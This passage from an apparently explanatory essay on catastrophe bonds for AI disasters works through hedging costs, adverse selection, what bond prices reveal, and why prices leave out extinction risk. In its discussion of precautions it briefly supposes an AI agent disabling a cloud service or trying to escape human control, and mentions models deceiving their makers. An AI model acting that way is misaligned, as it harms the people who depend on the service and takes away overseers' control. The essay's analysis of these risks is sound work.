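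Both figures are well below the 8 to 12 points in the corrected estimate, so the link with share prices does not by itself make the bond unsellable. A more cautious investor might need more. If she values an extra dollar in proportion to the inverse cube of her wealth, she needs 3.9 points when her wealth falls by a fifth and 16 points when it halves.

Reti and Weil reply that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares. Suppose a fund holds $10 million of an AI bond and expects a disaster to cut AI share prices by 30 percent. To recover $10 million, it has to sell short about $33 million of shares, which means borrowing them, selling them, and buying them back later. If those shares normally return 5 percentage points a year more than cash, the hedge costs about $1.7 million a year on average. The bond pays $1 million to $1.4 million a year on Reti and Weil's figures, so a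 fully hedged fund would lose money.

The hedge could also be riskier than the bond. If AI shares rose 40 percent in a year without a disaster, the fund would lose $13 million on the short sale, more than it could lose on the bond. Options that pay only when shares fall would limit this risk, but the fund would have to buy new ones regularly. And a disaster might meet the bond's trigger with little effect on share prices, for example if one provider had a long outage and its customers switched to competitors.

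A partial hedge makes more sense. An investor who already owns AI shares could sell a few when she buys the bond, which would bring her total exposure to AI back to where it was. The coupon compensates her for the remaining risk of loss.

### What the price would reveal

Supporters of AI bonds also hope that the bonds' prices would show how dangerous investors think AI is. The main obstacle, Trout and colleagues argue, is that buyers know much less than developers do.

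Investors who can't tell safer developers from riskier ones may overcharge the safer ones and drive them out of the market. Suppose one developer has an expected loss of 1 percent and another has 5 percent. At a multiple of 3, investors would charge both 9 percent, based on the average expected loss of 3 percent. The safer developer would pay only 3 percent if investors knew its risk, so it may decide not to buy cover. Investors would then realise that only the riskier developer remains and raise the price to 15 percent. Reti and Weil's safety index would prevent this if investors could use it to reliably tell the two developers apart.

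Developers' private knowledge also reaches everyone else slowly. Anyone who bought an OpenAI bond in the four weeks before the company told Australia about the Medicare intrusion would not have known about the intrusion.

Prices can still respond quickly to public information. Bids for the riskier class of the pandemic bond fell to 5 cents on the dollar more than six weeks before the trigger, as deaths from COVID-19 rose. Investors could follow those deaths in official reports, but the early evidence of an AI disaster may exist only in a developer's records. A price can't reflect that evidence unless someone who has seen it trades. The developer's employees would know the most, but they are also the people the company or the law would be most likely to bar from trading.

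A coupon is also hard to translate into a probability, because investors may demand the same coupon whether they fear a disaster or merely dislike an unfamiliar contract. Suppose an AI bond pays 10 percentage points above the risk-free rate. That implies an expected loss of 4.4 percent at the market's average multiple of 2.29, 2 percent at a multiple of 5, and 0.25 to 0.5 percent at Credit Suisse's multiples of 20 to 40.

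Outsiders would learn more by comparing two developers' bonds. If both bonds had the same trigger and maturity, investors' dislike of the format would affect both prices about equally, and most of the difference between the prices would reflect the companies. The comparison would have to use the prices at which investors traded the bonds. In Reti and Weil's design, the index sets each developer's surcharge, so a difference in coupons would only reflect the index.

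### Why the price leaves out extinction

Bond prices cannot reflect the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to receive a payout or bear the loss of principal. A government bill, the alternative investment, would be equally worthless, so investors have no reason to demand a higher coupon for that risk.

Let p be the chance in a given year of a survivable disaster that triggers the bond, and q the chance of extinction. The bill returns r, and the bond returns r + s if nothing happens. Investors who care only about average returns are indifferent when

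(1 − p − q) × (1 + r + s) = (1 − q) × (1 + r)

which gives

s = (1 + r) × p / (1 − p − q)

With r at 4 percent and p at 2 percent, the results are:

| Chance of extinction per year (q) | Coupon above the bill's return (s) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.12 points |
| 1% | 2.14 points |
| 10% | 2.36 points |

A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction adds only 0.02 percentage points to the coupon. Raising the yearly chance of a survivable disaster by the same amount, from 2 to 3 percent, adds 1.09 points, or 50 times as much. The 0.02-point increase arises only because survivable disasters make up a slightly larger share of the futures in which the investor is alive. So a low coupon would not be evidence that AI is unlikely to kill everyone.

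Reti and Weil nevertheless claim that the bonds would make extinction less likely by rewarding developers for better safety standards. They don't explain how, but the claim is plausible where one precaution reduces the risk of both extinction and smaller disasters. For example, better monitoring of AI agents, or a reliable way to shut them down, might stop both an agent about to disable a cloud service and one trying to escape human control permanently.

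Other precautions would not lower the developer's premiums. Suppose a developer has a $100 million bond, pays premiums of five times the expected loss, and can afford one of two measures, each costing $4 million a year. Backup systems would cut the expected loss from outages from 2 to 1 percent, saving $5 million a year in premiums. Research on whether future models might deceive their makers would halve a small risk of extinction but save nothing in premiums. The bond gives the developer a reason to choose the backups, and if its safety budget is fixed, the research would go unfunded.

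The index could correct this by giving points for the research. Investors wouldn't ask for that, since it wouldn't reduce their losses, and they might prefer an index without it. A regulator or standards body would have to require these points.

Weil has suggested another way to make developers pay for risks that no one could collect on. According to Trout and colleagues, he wants courts to award larger punitive damages after a near miss, to reflect the harm that might have followed. Suppose a court finds that an incident carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people, and values each life at $10 million. The damages would be

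0.001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 billion

If a bond covered punitive awards for near misses, investors would have a reason to care about the worst outcomes, because they could lose money on a near miss and would survive to bear the loss. But they can't lose more than their principal. A $500 million bond would pay the same for a $10 billion award as for a $1 billion award, so its price would reflect how often near misses happened but hardly reflect how bad the disasters could have been. Large punitive awards would also make developers harder to insure, and Trout and colleagues report that scholars disagree about whether the awards would do more good than harm.
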